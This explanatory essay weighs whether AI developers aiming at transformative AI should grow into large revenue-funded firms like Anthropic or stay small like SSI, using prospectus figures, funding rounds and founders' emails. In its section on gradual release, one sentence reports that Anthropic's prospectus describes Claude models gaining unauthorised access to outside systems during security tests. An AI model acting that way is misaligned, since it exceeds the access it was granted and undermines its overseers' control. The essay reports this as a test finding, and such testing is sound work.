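# Should small AI developers grow into large firms before building transformative AI, or stay small?

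## Small and large AI developers, and the two routes to transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies intend to build it, or something close to it, but they disagree about what sort of company should try. Some sell AI products now and use the revenue to build larger models. Others sell little or nothing, keep a small research staff and rely on investors' money.

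Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which the researcher Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, has around 50 staff and has raised about $8 billion, according to *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* by the forecasting company FutureSearch. It has no product and no revenue, as Dina reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is much larger. It employed 5,300 people on 30 September 2026, according to its stock-market prospectus, as cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its revenue over the twelve months to that date at $35 billion. Should a small developer that aims to build transformative AI first grow into a firm like Anthropic, or stay small like SSI?

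The companies seldom use the phrase "transformative AI". They talk about AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can) or about superintelligence, which exceeds human intellectual ability across a broad range of tasks. Those words describe what a system can do, whereas "transformative" describes its effect on the world. Cheap AI well short of superintelligence might transform the economy if enough firms used it, and a superintelligence that its builder kept isolated for a year would not be transformative during that year.

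The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given date, and the developers that make them. FutureSearch counts a model as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index or, when a lab releases nothing, if reporting and independent experts establish that the model is equally capable. A neolab is a research-led AI company, founded since about 2024, usually by well-known researchers, that raises large sums before it has much product or revenue. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded in two years, fewer than 35 per cent of which had released anything commercial.

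### What "small" measures

People who call a lab small may mean its headcount, its capital or its valuation. Capital is the money a lab has raised, which at these companies is largely for buying compute, the processing power that AI models need. Valuation is the price that investors put on the whole company, which the company cannot spend. A valuation is "pre-money" if it excludes the cash that investors are putting in, and "post-money" if it includes it. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion pre-money, or $840 billion post-money.

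The figures for the big firms are inexact. OpenAI's headcount comes from Tetley (2026), who cites a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed sources, that the company had about 4,500 staff in March and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year. Its capital and valuation come from Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI 100* (2026), a ranking of private AI companies. That ranking lists Anthropic as having raised $126.8 billion, but Anthropic reported $141.1 billion by June, so such totals may be off by a tenth. Anthropic has since gone public. Its value at the first day's close comes from Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, and the sum raised comes from The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

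| Developer | Staff | Capital raised | Valuation | Capital per employee | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | about 50 | about $8 billion | $32 billion, before Nvidia's investment | $160 million | FutureSearch; Singh |
| Reflection AI | about 230 | about $4.6 billion | $25 billion pre-money, March 2026 | $20 million | FutureSearch |
| OpenAI | about 4,500, March 2026 | $186.4 billion | $852 billion | $41 million | Tetley; Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners |
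| Anthropic | 5,300, September 2026 | $141.1 billion by June 2026, then over $107 billion at its listing | $1.75 trillion, 19 November 2026 | $27 million before the listing, about $47 million after | IBTimes UK; thezvi; The Korea Times; Gulf News |

Anthropic has about a hundred times SSI's staff and 55 times its valuation, but before the listing it had raised only about 18 times as much money. SSI has raised by far the most money per employee of the four, although its exact total is uncertain. Neither SSI nor the chipmaker Nvidia disclosed the size of Nvidia's July 2026 investment in SSI. Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. Estimates of what SSI had raised before then range from about $2 billion to a little over $3 billion. SSI ranks first per employee under any of these estimates. Reflection AI, a neolab that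 publishes its models for anyone to download, has more than four times SSI's staff but has raised only a little over half as much money.

A lab that has raised less money can also end up with more compute. Thinking Machines, the neolab of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has raised a little over $2 billion, a quarter of SSI's total. It also has an agreement with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of computing systems, measured by the electric power they draw, starting in early 2027. FutureSearch's median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 0.9 gigawatts for Thinking Machines and 0.29 for SSI, with very wide ranges around both. OpenAI's Stargate project is heading for about 10 gigawatts.

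SSI stays small mostly in headcount and sales. But it expects to multiply its compute tenfold within a year, and its co-founder Daniel Levy responded to the Nvidia deal by saying, "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer."

### Where the compute goes

AI developers use compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. In experiments, researchers train many small or partial models to find out which changes to the data, design or training method help, and they discard most of these models. A final training run applies the chosen data, design and method at full scale to produce the model that the developer will use or release. Inference means running finished models. Much of it serves customers, but staff and AI agents inside the company also use its models to write code or help with research.

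Anthropic's prospectus gives an unusually good view of this split at one large firm. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion (at most 27 per cent) and free users for up to $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about 66 per cent, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The accounts do not separate experiments from final runs. Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides that pool among uses.

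The split matters because a lab with no customers can use all its compute for research. On the figures above, outside users take at most 34% of Anthropic's compute, so a lab with no users would need at least about two-thirds of Anthropic's total to match its research compute. With the same total, it would have up to about 1.5 times as much for research. A year earlier, when outside users took nearly half of a much smaller pool, it would have had almost twice as much.

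That advantage is small compared with the gaps in total spending. Reflection AI rents its compute for $150 million a month, about a tenth of Anthropic's average monthly bill in the first half of 2026. SSI has not published its spending, but Anthropic's research and internal compute over those six months cost about three-quarters of what SSI has raised in total. That comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's research figure also covers work on the next commercial Claude and its staff's everyday use of the current one. A lab with a single idea to test may need far less.

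Customers also bring in money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers used roughly a quarter of its compute and paid it $16.29 billion, nearly twice its total compute bill. Until quite recently, Anthropic too relied largely on investors' money. In the first half of 2025, its customers paid $1.16 billion, only half of its $2.33 billion compute bill, and investors had to cover the rest along with all its other costs.

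Anthropic has spent little of that money since then. By June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. The $9.4 billion difference is not much more than SSI has raised in total. But Anthropic has not yet received, or been billed for, most of the compute it has ordered.

### The two routes, step by step

A developer that grows first goes round a loop:

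1. It trains a model good enough to sell.
2. It builds products on the model and finds customers.
3. It uses the revenue, and the investment that revenue attracts, to order more compute.
4. It trains a better model and returns to step 2, until some version of the model is transformative.

OpenAI described the middle of this loop in its February announcement, naming compute, distribution and capital as what it needed to meet demand. The last cycles of the loop look different for Anthropic. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

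The delay in step 3 makes the loop hard to leave. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows what customers will want. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the machines, and it can leave those contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the hardware is in place. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. A firm with these commitments has to keep growing, whatever its founders come to think about the pace of AI.

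A developer that goes directly has a shorter list, and no loop:

1. It raises money on the strength of its founders' records and a research idea.
2. A small team works on the idea at modest scale.
3. When the results justify it, the developer buys far more compute and scales the idea up.
4. Its first release is the goal itself, or close to it.

SSI calls this the "straight shot" (The Decoder, *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*). It spent two years on step 2 and announced in July 2026 that its research had become worth scaling, which puts it at step 3.

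Outsiders have almost no way to check that. A company with products gets constant feedback from customers and public rankings, and SSI gets neither. The best external evidence is that Nvidia decided to invest after an unusual look at SSI's closely guarded research. But Nvidia also had commercial reasons to invest, since SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips and the deal brings it over to Nvidia's. Another obvious risk of the direct route is that the money runs out between steps 2 and 4, when the company has nothing to sell.

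Many developers don't fit neatly into either list. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a platform for customising AI models, and has released its own large model, Inkling, which entered the Artificial Analysis index of model capability in thirteenth place. FutureSearch thinks Thinking Machines is the neolab most likely to become a great business without ever reaching the frontier. Reflection AI released its first downloadable model, Beam 1.0, in October 2026. It scored 30 on the same index, when the fifth-place score was 54. Ineffable Intelligence, which the reinforcement-learning researcher David Silver founded in late 2025, is closer to a straight shot. It has $1.1 billion and no product, and it plans to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human data. Discovery Loop, which Google's Jeff Dean founded in 2026, aims to automate research, and FutureSearch expects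 it to do so mostly with other developers' models.

A company can also move along the scale. Anthropic had $41 million of revenue in 2023 and about 940 staff at the end of 2024.

### Whether small developers will grow, and whether they should

Arguments about the two routes tend to mix a prediction about whether small developers will become large before anyone builds transformative AI with a recommendation about whether they should.

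OpenAI once had a hard limit of 150 employees and let people go to enforce it, according to FutureSearch, and Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in 21 months. Both companies grew large, which seems to show that small labs tend to grow, but they are only two cases, and they are well known partly because they grew. They are therefore weak evidence of what a lab with SSI's money will do. The answer also depends on whether growth is measured by capital or headcount. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will raise $12.5 billion in total by the end of 2028, while its forecast of senior hires from the three biggest labs rises only from two people to three. On that forecast, SSI gains much more capital and compute but may hardly grow in headcount.

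FutureSearch predicts, "If transformative intelligence arrives on the incumbents' timelines, it arrives from the incumbents." It argues that anyone who funds a neolab must doubt that recursive self-improvement is coming soon, because if it is, the developers with the best models and the most compute will extend their lead before a newcomer can catch up. If progress with current methods stalls instead, newcomers have time, and a different idea might restart it.

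FutureSearch's forecasts leave more room for SSI to build superhuman AI first than its conclusion suggests. Its median date for SSI's first frontier model is April 2031, with a range from November 2027 to July 2039, and it expects some developer to build superhuman AI around 2031. The incumbents still look like the better bet, because matching the top five is easier than being first, but the forecast does not rule SSI out.

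Even a confident prediction of what will happen to small labs would not settle what they should do. Someone could expect every small lab to grow and regret it, because contracts and shareholders will push them to move too fast. Someone else could give SSI a one in twenty chance of success and still want it to try, if its approach was more likely to produce a system that people can control. A plan that is likely to succeed is not worth recommending if its success would do harm. Predictions matter here mainly because they show what is feasible. If fifty people cannot build transformative AI with any amount of computing power they could plausibly get, then advising a lab to stay at fifty amounts to advising it to leave the job to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

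## The case for growing first

OpenAI's founders started a small non-profit laboratory, but within two years they concluded that no small non-profit could afford to build AGI. Anthropic's founders, who came from OpenAI, agreed about the cost. They also wanted to build large models because they thought safety researchers needed powerful systems to study. Both companies now sell AI products to fund the development of better models.

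### What OpenAI's founders wrote about money

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought many of the top 50 or so researchers would join. Under his proposal, the technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and the staff would get start-up-like pay if the project worked. TechEmails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the record of Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman. OpenAI launched that December as a non-profit, although Musk had written in November that an ordinary company alongside a non-profit would probably be better.

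The November email comes from a collection that OpenAI (2024) published to defend itself against Musk. The collection also shows how Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI long before SSI, came to care more about compute. In February 2016 he told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, which come from top people, and that large clusters of computers mattered less. By June 2017 he was stressing the clusters. He explained that a lab can use compute to run one big experiment quickly or to run many experiments in parallel, and he credited the big, quick experiments with 95 per cent of progress. Until recently nobody could spread a single experiment efficiently over many machines, so Google's huge clusters only let it run more experiments, and a university lab could still compete. Once researchers learned to combine hundreds of chips in one run, they could run an experiment a hundred times bigger in about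 the same time. As a result, he told Musk, the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

A month later Sutskever gave figures for this. He observed that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments. If so, the hardware a lab can use in those ten days limits what it can discover. He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year, and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. Hardware spending would have to grow exponentially after that, but he believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough for AGI.

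That estimate now looks far too low, since Anthropic spent almost as much on compute in the first half of 2026. But the email also lists ideas that researchers still needed to build AGI, such as how a system could use what it learns about one thing to understand another. Sutskever assumed that they would find these ideas once their computers were fast enough. Someone who thinks the ideas are still missing could read his email as a case for a research lab.

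Greg Brockman, another co-founder, outlined the path in July 2017: a research non-profit until the end of the year, a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018, and a government project at an unknown date. OpenAI says Musk agreed on the for-profit and then demanded majority ownership, full control and the chief executive role. Two co-founders objected that he would hold too much power, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, which draws on emails from the court case.

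Musk left in February 2018. In an earlier post about the dispute, OpenAI published an email he had forwarded that month. The email proposed that OpenAI attach itself to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". Tesla would get self-driving to work within two or three years, sell many more cars as a result and spend the revenue on AI. This was an early version of the revenue loop, with cars as the product. In December Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

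OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and it was trying to discredit an opponent in court. But both sides agreed at the time that the project needed far more money, and they fought over who would control the company that raised it.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company inside its non-profit. The company's first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit still controls it, but investors' returns are no longer capped.

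### Why Anthropic builds and sells frontier models

A small group of former OpenAI researchers, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company explained why it builds large models in a March 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*. It argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods, such as having models criticise each other's answers, work only if the models are fairly capable. If large models are dangerous, the evidence will also have to come from large models. Because these models are expensive, a safety lab that won't pay for them can study only systems far less advanced than the ones that matter. Anthropic admitted that building large models might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

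Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude only once the gap between it and other companies' public models had narrowed, aiming to stay close to the frontier without pushing it forward. That restraint did not last. Writing about the prospectus in late 2026, thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model on offer. The 2023 argument is a good reason to have a frontier model, but a much weaker reason to have the leading one.

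The argument does not strictly require customers, because a government or a very rich donor could pay for the research. But OpenAI's founders looked for money on that scale and decided that only investors, who expect a business, would provide it.

### The revenue loop in numbers

Anthropic reported that its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. A run rate can overstate annual revenue because one good month is multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, supports the May figure by showing second-quarter revenue equivalent to about $46 billion a year.

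The full-year figures are the most reliable because US rules require auditors to check them before a company lists. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Operating losses, which exclude accounting charges for Anthropic's rising valuation, also grew, from $551 million to $2.98 billion and then $8.06 billion. The last figure includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement. So for three years the loop did not pay for itself, and investors covered the difference.

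The table compares revenue with the cost of compute and infrastructure. Its figures come from Tom's Hardware, thezvi and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which covers the third quarter of 2026. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the totals and ratios in those reports.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | about $0.4 billion | about $0.9 billion | $0.40 |
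| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | about $0.63 |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $9.8 billion | about $1.73 |

For a developer that wants to build transformative AI, the most important effect of growth is on research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about five times as much on research and internal compute as it had a year earlier, while its operating loss shrank from $2.1 billion to $693 million. A lab with no customers would have needed investors to fund all of that spending.

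Revenue growth also attracts investment. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation shortly before it filed confidentially for its listing in June 2026, according to Fiegerman's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (2026). The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and about $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders.

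The link from better models back to revenue also looks strong. Models less than six months old brought in over 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*. By the measure explained in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, customers were spending an average of about $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier.

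The accounts are weaker evidence on whether compute made the models better. Anthropic's choice of product may have mattered as much. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits the company's early focus on training models to write code. A rival with the same compute and worse judgement would not have had the same results.

### Where the loop can fail

Anthropic has to forecast demand more than a year ahead, and it loses money if its guess is too high or too low. In the third quarter of 2026 it had ordered too little compute, so it bought more on short contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals. It also slipped back to an operating loss, of $567 million (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, it would have made an operating profit, but its operating margin excluding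 that charge and stock-based pay still fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

Ordering too much compute could be worse than ordering too little. Anthropic's five largest compute deals should eventually cost $103 billion a year, but its revenue in the third quarter was running at about $68 billion a year. In the first half of 2026, compute took 55 per cent of revenue. To keep the five deals within that share, Anthropic would need about $187 billion a year in revenue. If revenue keeps growing by 47 per cent a quarter, as it did in the third, Anthropic will reach that level in about eight months. At 10 per cent a quarter, it would take more than two and a half years.

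Growth had already slowed from 144 per cent the quarter before, and price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers supply about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. They add that some of the compute contracts are easier to get out of, such as the deal with SpaceX, which Anthropic can cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice.

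Another weakness is that models go out of date quickly. A conventional software firm can sell a program for years after writing it, but Anthropic has to keep paying for research to maintain its current revenue. After the cost of serving customers, Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue. OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic would keep about 55 cents if half of its research spending also counted as a cost of those sales. OnlyCFO admits that half is an arbitrary choice, but some correction of this kind seems right.

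Anthropic also depends heavily on companies with interests of their own. Amazon and Google invest in it, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Nearly half of its revenue passes through cloud marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run. When it listed, seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia and AMD, bought shares in a separate $26 billion private sale, according to The Korea Times. Anthropic will presumably spend much of that money on hardware from the same kinds of firm. If investors lose faith in AI, Anthropic's backers and suppliers will be in trouble at the same time.

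None of this has broken the loop so far, but it means that a small lab that copies Anthropic would be betting on demand as well as on its research, while competing with Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have the customers.

### The argument from continuous progress

OpenAI and Anthropic could have been lucky. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, and the economist Robin Hanson offer a more general argument for expecting large developers to build transformative AI first.

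In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has a very large effect. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Hanson took a related view in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that one project might suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson replied that capable systems come from many small improvements, which developers copy and buy from one another, so a single team working alone would struggle to outpace everyone else combined.

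Applied to companies, the argument has four premises:

1. AI capability rises without a large jump just before it becomes transformative.
2. Systems just short of transformative are already very valuable to customers.
3. The developers of those systems keep a good share of the value.
4. Money buys further progress faster than a poorer rival can make it by other means.

If all four hold, whoever takes the last step will already be rich, and probably large.

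A new idea that suddenly made a system much more capable would make premise 1 false, and SSI more or less hopes for this. Smooth progress could also have a sudden effect. If an AI can do 95 per cent of the work of AI research, the people who do the rest limit how fast it goes. Once AI can do the last 5 per cent too, research might speed up enormously, even though the AI itself has improved only a little.

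Premise 2 has the best evidence, since customers already pay $17 billion a quarter for models that nobody thinks have changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It could still fail shortly before transformative AI arrives. If the last stage of development takes only a few months, most businesses will not have time to reorganise around the new systems. A developer might also decide that its best model is worth more for its own research than as a product.

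Competition could undermine premise 3 by passing the gains on to customers, and suppliers could take much of what is left. This is more likely if developers can easily copy each other's improvements, as in Hanson's own picture, because they will then find it hard to charge much for them. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue. That suggests the premise holds for now, though the money also has to pay for research.

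Premise 4 fails if extra compute stops helping much, or if a cheaper method works as well. A lab with little money can also save a lot by imitating stronger models, but imitation doesn't help much with overtaking the leaders.

I would put most weight on premise 1, because the other three describe conditions that already seem to hold to some degree.

 The revenue figures can't test it, since steady progress up to now is compatible with a jump later.

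Even if the whole argument is sound, it mainly shows that a developer needs a lot of money. Investors can provide that money in advance if they expect the last step to pay, as they have for SSI, so a developer could be rich without many staff or any sales. The argument is also limited reassurance for a small lab that decides to grow, because even if the winner will be large, most labs that try to become large will not win.

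### The argument for gradual release

A company that sells its models has to release them, and defenders of growing first count this as an advantage. OpenAI at first put more emphasis on holding technology back. In November 2015 Altman planned for its bylaws to require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. By 2023 OpenAI was arguing that regularly releasing steadily better systems was a safety measure.

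One argument for growing first is that people, firms and governments adapt to AI by dealing with it. A series of modest changes gives them a chance to write rules, retrain workers and build defences, but a superintelligence released as a company's first product would not. A second argument is that large numbers of users find faults that a developer's own staff would miss. Sutskever has conceded some of this.

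Releasing a model can show a developer how people try to misuse it. Anthropic's prospectus estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of the company's 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). A lab with no customers would not have had this evidence, but it would not have served the customers who broke its policies either. Developers can also discover some serious faults without releasing a model. The prospectus describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests.

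Gradual release helps society adapt only if the steps are small and the public sees them soon after the developer does. A firm that uses its best model internally for months weakens both conditions. Sales also fund faster progress, which leaves less time to adapt to each step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already release new models every few months, so one more developer doing the same would teach the public little. The argument for gradual release applies to a small lab mainly if the lab gets well ahead of everyone else in secret, in which case the argument is very strong.

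### Whether growth changes the mission

Critics of this route say that a company that sells AI to fund a mission will end up putting sales ahead of the mission. They can point to OpenAI, which went from a non-profit to capped returns to uncapped ones in ten years. In his lawsuit, Musk accused OpenAI and Microsoft of using his donations to build a "for-profit monopoly", although he runs a competitor and had wanted a for-profit himself in 2017.

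Anthropic faces the same charge. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the prospectus, alongside a warning that the company cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose. Anthropic also warns that employees may leave if they feel it is neglecting its values. The risk of losing them is a real check on management, at least while they are hard to replace.

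Dario Amodei answered on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He argued that the new money strengthened this resolve. The company can also point to its legal form, the founders' control of 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and its decision to delay training a powerful new model over security concerns.

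A large developer can have enough money to wait. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, and the listing and private sale added about $105 billion. That would cover its five largest compute deals at their full rate for more than two years without any revenue. A lab about to run out of cash could not wait that long.

But a long pause would still be very costly, because Anthropic's revenue depends so heavily on recent models that it could expect customers to start leaving for rivals within a couple of missed releases. The prospectus is also more guarded than Amodei was. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down at the frontier only if the rest of the industry does too.

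## The case for staying small

Part of SSI's appeal is that a lab with nothing to sell cannot put sales ahead of its mission. Sutskever also thinks AI still lacks at least one basic idea, and that good researchers are more likely to find it if they have no customers to serve. If he is right, a lab that grows first may spend years on work that brings it no closer to its goal.

### SSI from 2024 to 2026

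Sutskever helped remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, then helped bring him back, and left the company in May 2024. A month later he founded SSI with Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. They promised "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that they called their approach "scale in peace".

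In September 2024 SSI had ten employees and raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. The investment firm Greenoaks led that round, and Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, took part, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). SSI had published no research, so investors were presumably paying mostly for Sutskever's record.

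While SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, Meta offered to buy it. Sutskever refused, but Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta, and Sutskever replaced him. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutskever that a co-founder would be unlikely to leave a lab that was making many breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that the move let Gross cash out quickly, and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. Gross knew far more about the research than any outside investor, so his exit is mild evidence against SSI, although the rest of the staff also knew the research and stayed.

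Nvidia and SSI announced their deal on 27 July 2026. The reported figure of $5 billion comes from unnamed sources, including a person CNA cites as briefed on the deal. According to NVIDIA (2026), SSI will also get access to enough of the new Vera Rubin systems to increase its compute by an order of magnitude, and the two companies will work together on Nvidia's current and future hardware.

Nvidia's decision to invest after seeing SSI's research is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Nvidia was already a shareholder and the deal came together within weeks. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) adds that Nvidia will probably get its money back through SSI's purchases of processors. Nvidia would therefore probably lose less than most investors if the research failed.

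Sources also disagree about how much SSI has raised. Globes reports $7 billion, and Singh, citing The Economist, reports $8 billion. The higher figure fits the individual rounds better, since the first two add up to the $3 billion Sutskever cited in the interview, and Nvidia's reported $5 billion brings the total to $8 billion. Globes may have left out the 2024 round.

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides had invested in SSI, said that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Other people in the industry posted about an impressive new model without naming its maker, and rumours spread that SSI had built a system that keeps learning after its initial training. SSI does not appear to have released anything by mid-November. The rumours are weak evidence, but Baker's remark suggests that SSI may be willing to release something well short of superintelligence.

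### Why Sutskever wants to stay out of the market

In Sutskever's account, AI researchers tried many different ideas from about 2012 to 2020, then from 2020 to 2025 mostly scaled up one recipe, training large networks on more and more data. Companies liked this recipe because they could expect a better model if they bought more data and compute, whereas hiring researchers to look for new ideas might produce nothing. As a result, Sutskever argues, everyone started to do the same thing, and there are now more AI companies than ideas.

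Sutskever thinks the recipe will keep producing better models for a while and then "peter out", because current systems are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, mostly without a teacher scoring each move, and he takes this as proof that a better way of learning exists. He told Patel that he had opinions about how it works but could not discuss them freely.

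If an idea is missing, a company that tries something different could add far more than another that follows the standard recipe, even if the different approach will probably fail. Trying something different is also more sensible for a lab with SSI's resources. Sutskever accepts that compute becomes one of the big differences between companies when they all use the same methods, so a smaller lab that copied OpenAI would expect to lose.

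But large companies also produce new ideas. Nvidia's announcement lists Sutskever's own contributions, which came from organizations of different sizes. He worked on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current boom, with two colleagues at the University of Toronto. OpenAI was still fairly small when it built the first GPT models. Google was already one of the world's largest companies when it produced sequence-to-sequence learning, an early method for machine translation. It also owned the lab that built AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. OpenAI had a large business by the time it released o1, its first reasoning model. A few people can have an important idea inside a very large firm if the firm leaves them alone and lets them use its computers.

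So the case for SSI has to be that large firms don't leave such people alone for long enough. Sutskever argues that a company in the market is in a "rat race" and has to make hard trade-offs to keep up with its competitors. It needs engineers and salespeople, and it has to put many of its researchers to work on product features. It also splits its research computing among many projects and kinds of data, which is one reason he thinks SSI's smaller budget goes further than it seems.

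Anthropic's dependence on its newest models gives this some support. Anthropic can easily fund a side project that might take ten years, but it can't stake the company on one. SSI can, although it has much less to fall back on if its idea is wrong.

It is hard to say what would prove Sutskever wrong about the standard recipe. Anthropic's sales do not count against him, because he expects the companies that use the recipe to earn "stupendous" revenue even if their progress stalls. A model built with current methods would count against him if it could learn an unfamiliar job as quickly and reliably as a person.

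### His reasons for changing course

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight for superintelligence, Sutskever answered, "Maybe." He gave two reasons why it might not.

One practical problem is that transformative systems may take a long time to arrive, and a company without revenue cannot wait forever. Sutskever expects it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman. A well-funded lab might manage without sales for 5 years, but if it takes 20, SSI would have to persuade investors to support it into the 2040s on the strength of secret research. Sutskever says he might change the plan if timelines are long, and much of his own range is. Asked how SSI would make money, he said that it was focusing on research and that the answer would reveal itself.

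His other reason is that he thinks the public needs to see powerful AI. He said he had changed his mind about this over the previous year. People find it very hard to imagine systems that don't exist yet, including most of the people who build them, and reading an essay about future AI affects them far less than watching it work. He predicts that once AI feels powerful, its developers will become much more cautious, fierce competitors will cooperate on safety, and governments and the public will want to act.

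This argument for early release doesn't depend on a revenue loop, because a small lab could show its system to the public without building a sales force. But showing it would also help rivals. Sutskever expects that a lab's breakthrough would show other companies that something different is possible, even if they couldn't see how it worked, and that they would then scramble to reproduce it. He thinks several very powerful AIs will probably appear at about the same time. Imitation is a bigger threat to SSI than to Anthropic, because SSI has no existing customers to keep while it looks for its next advantage.

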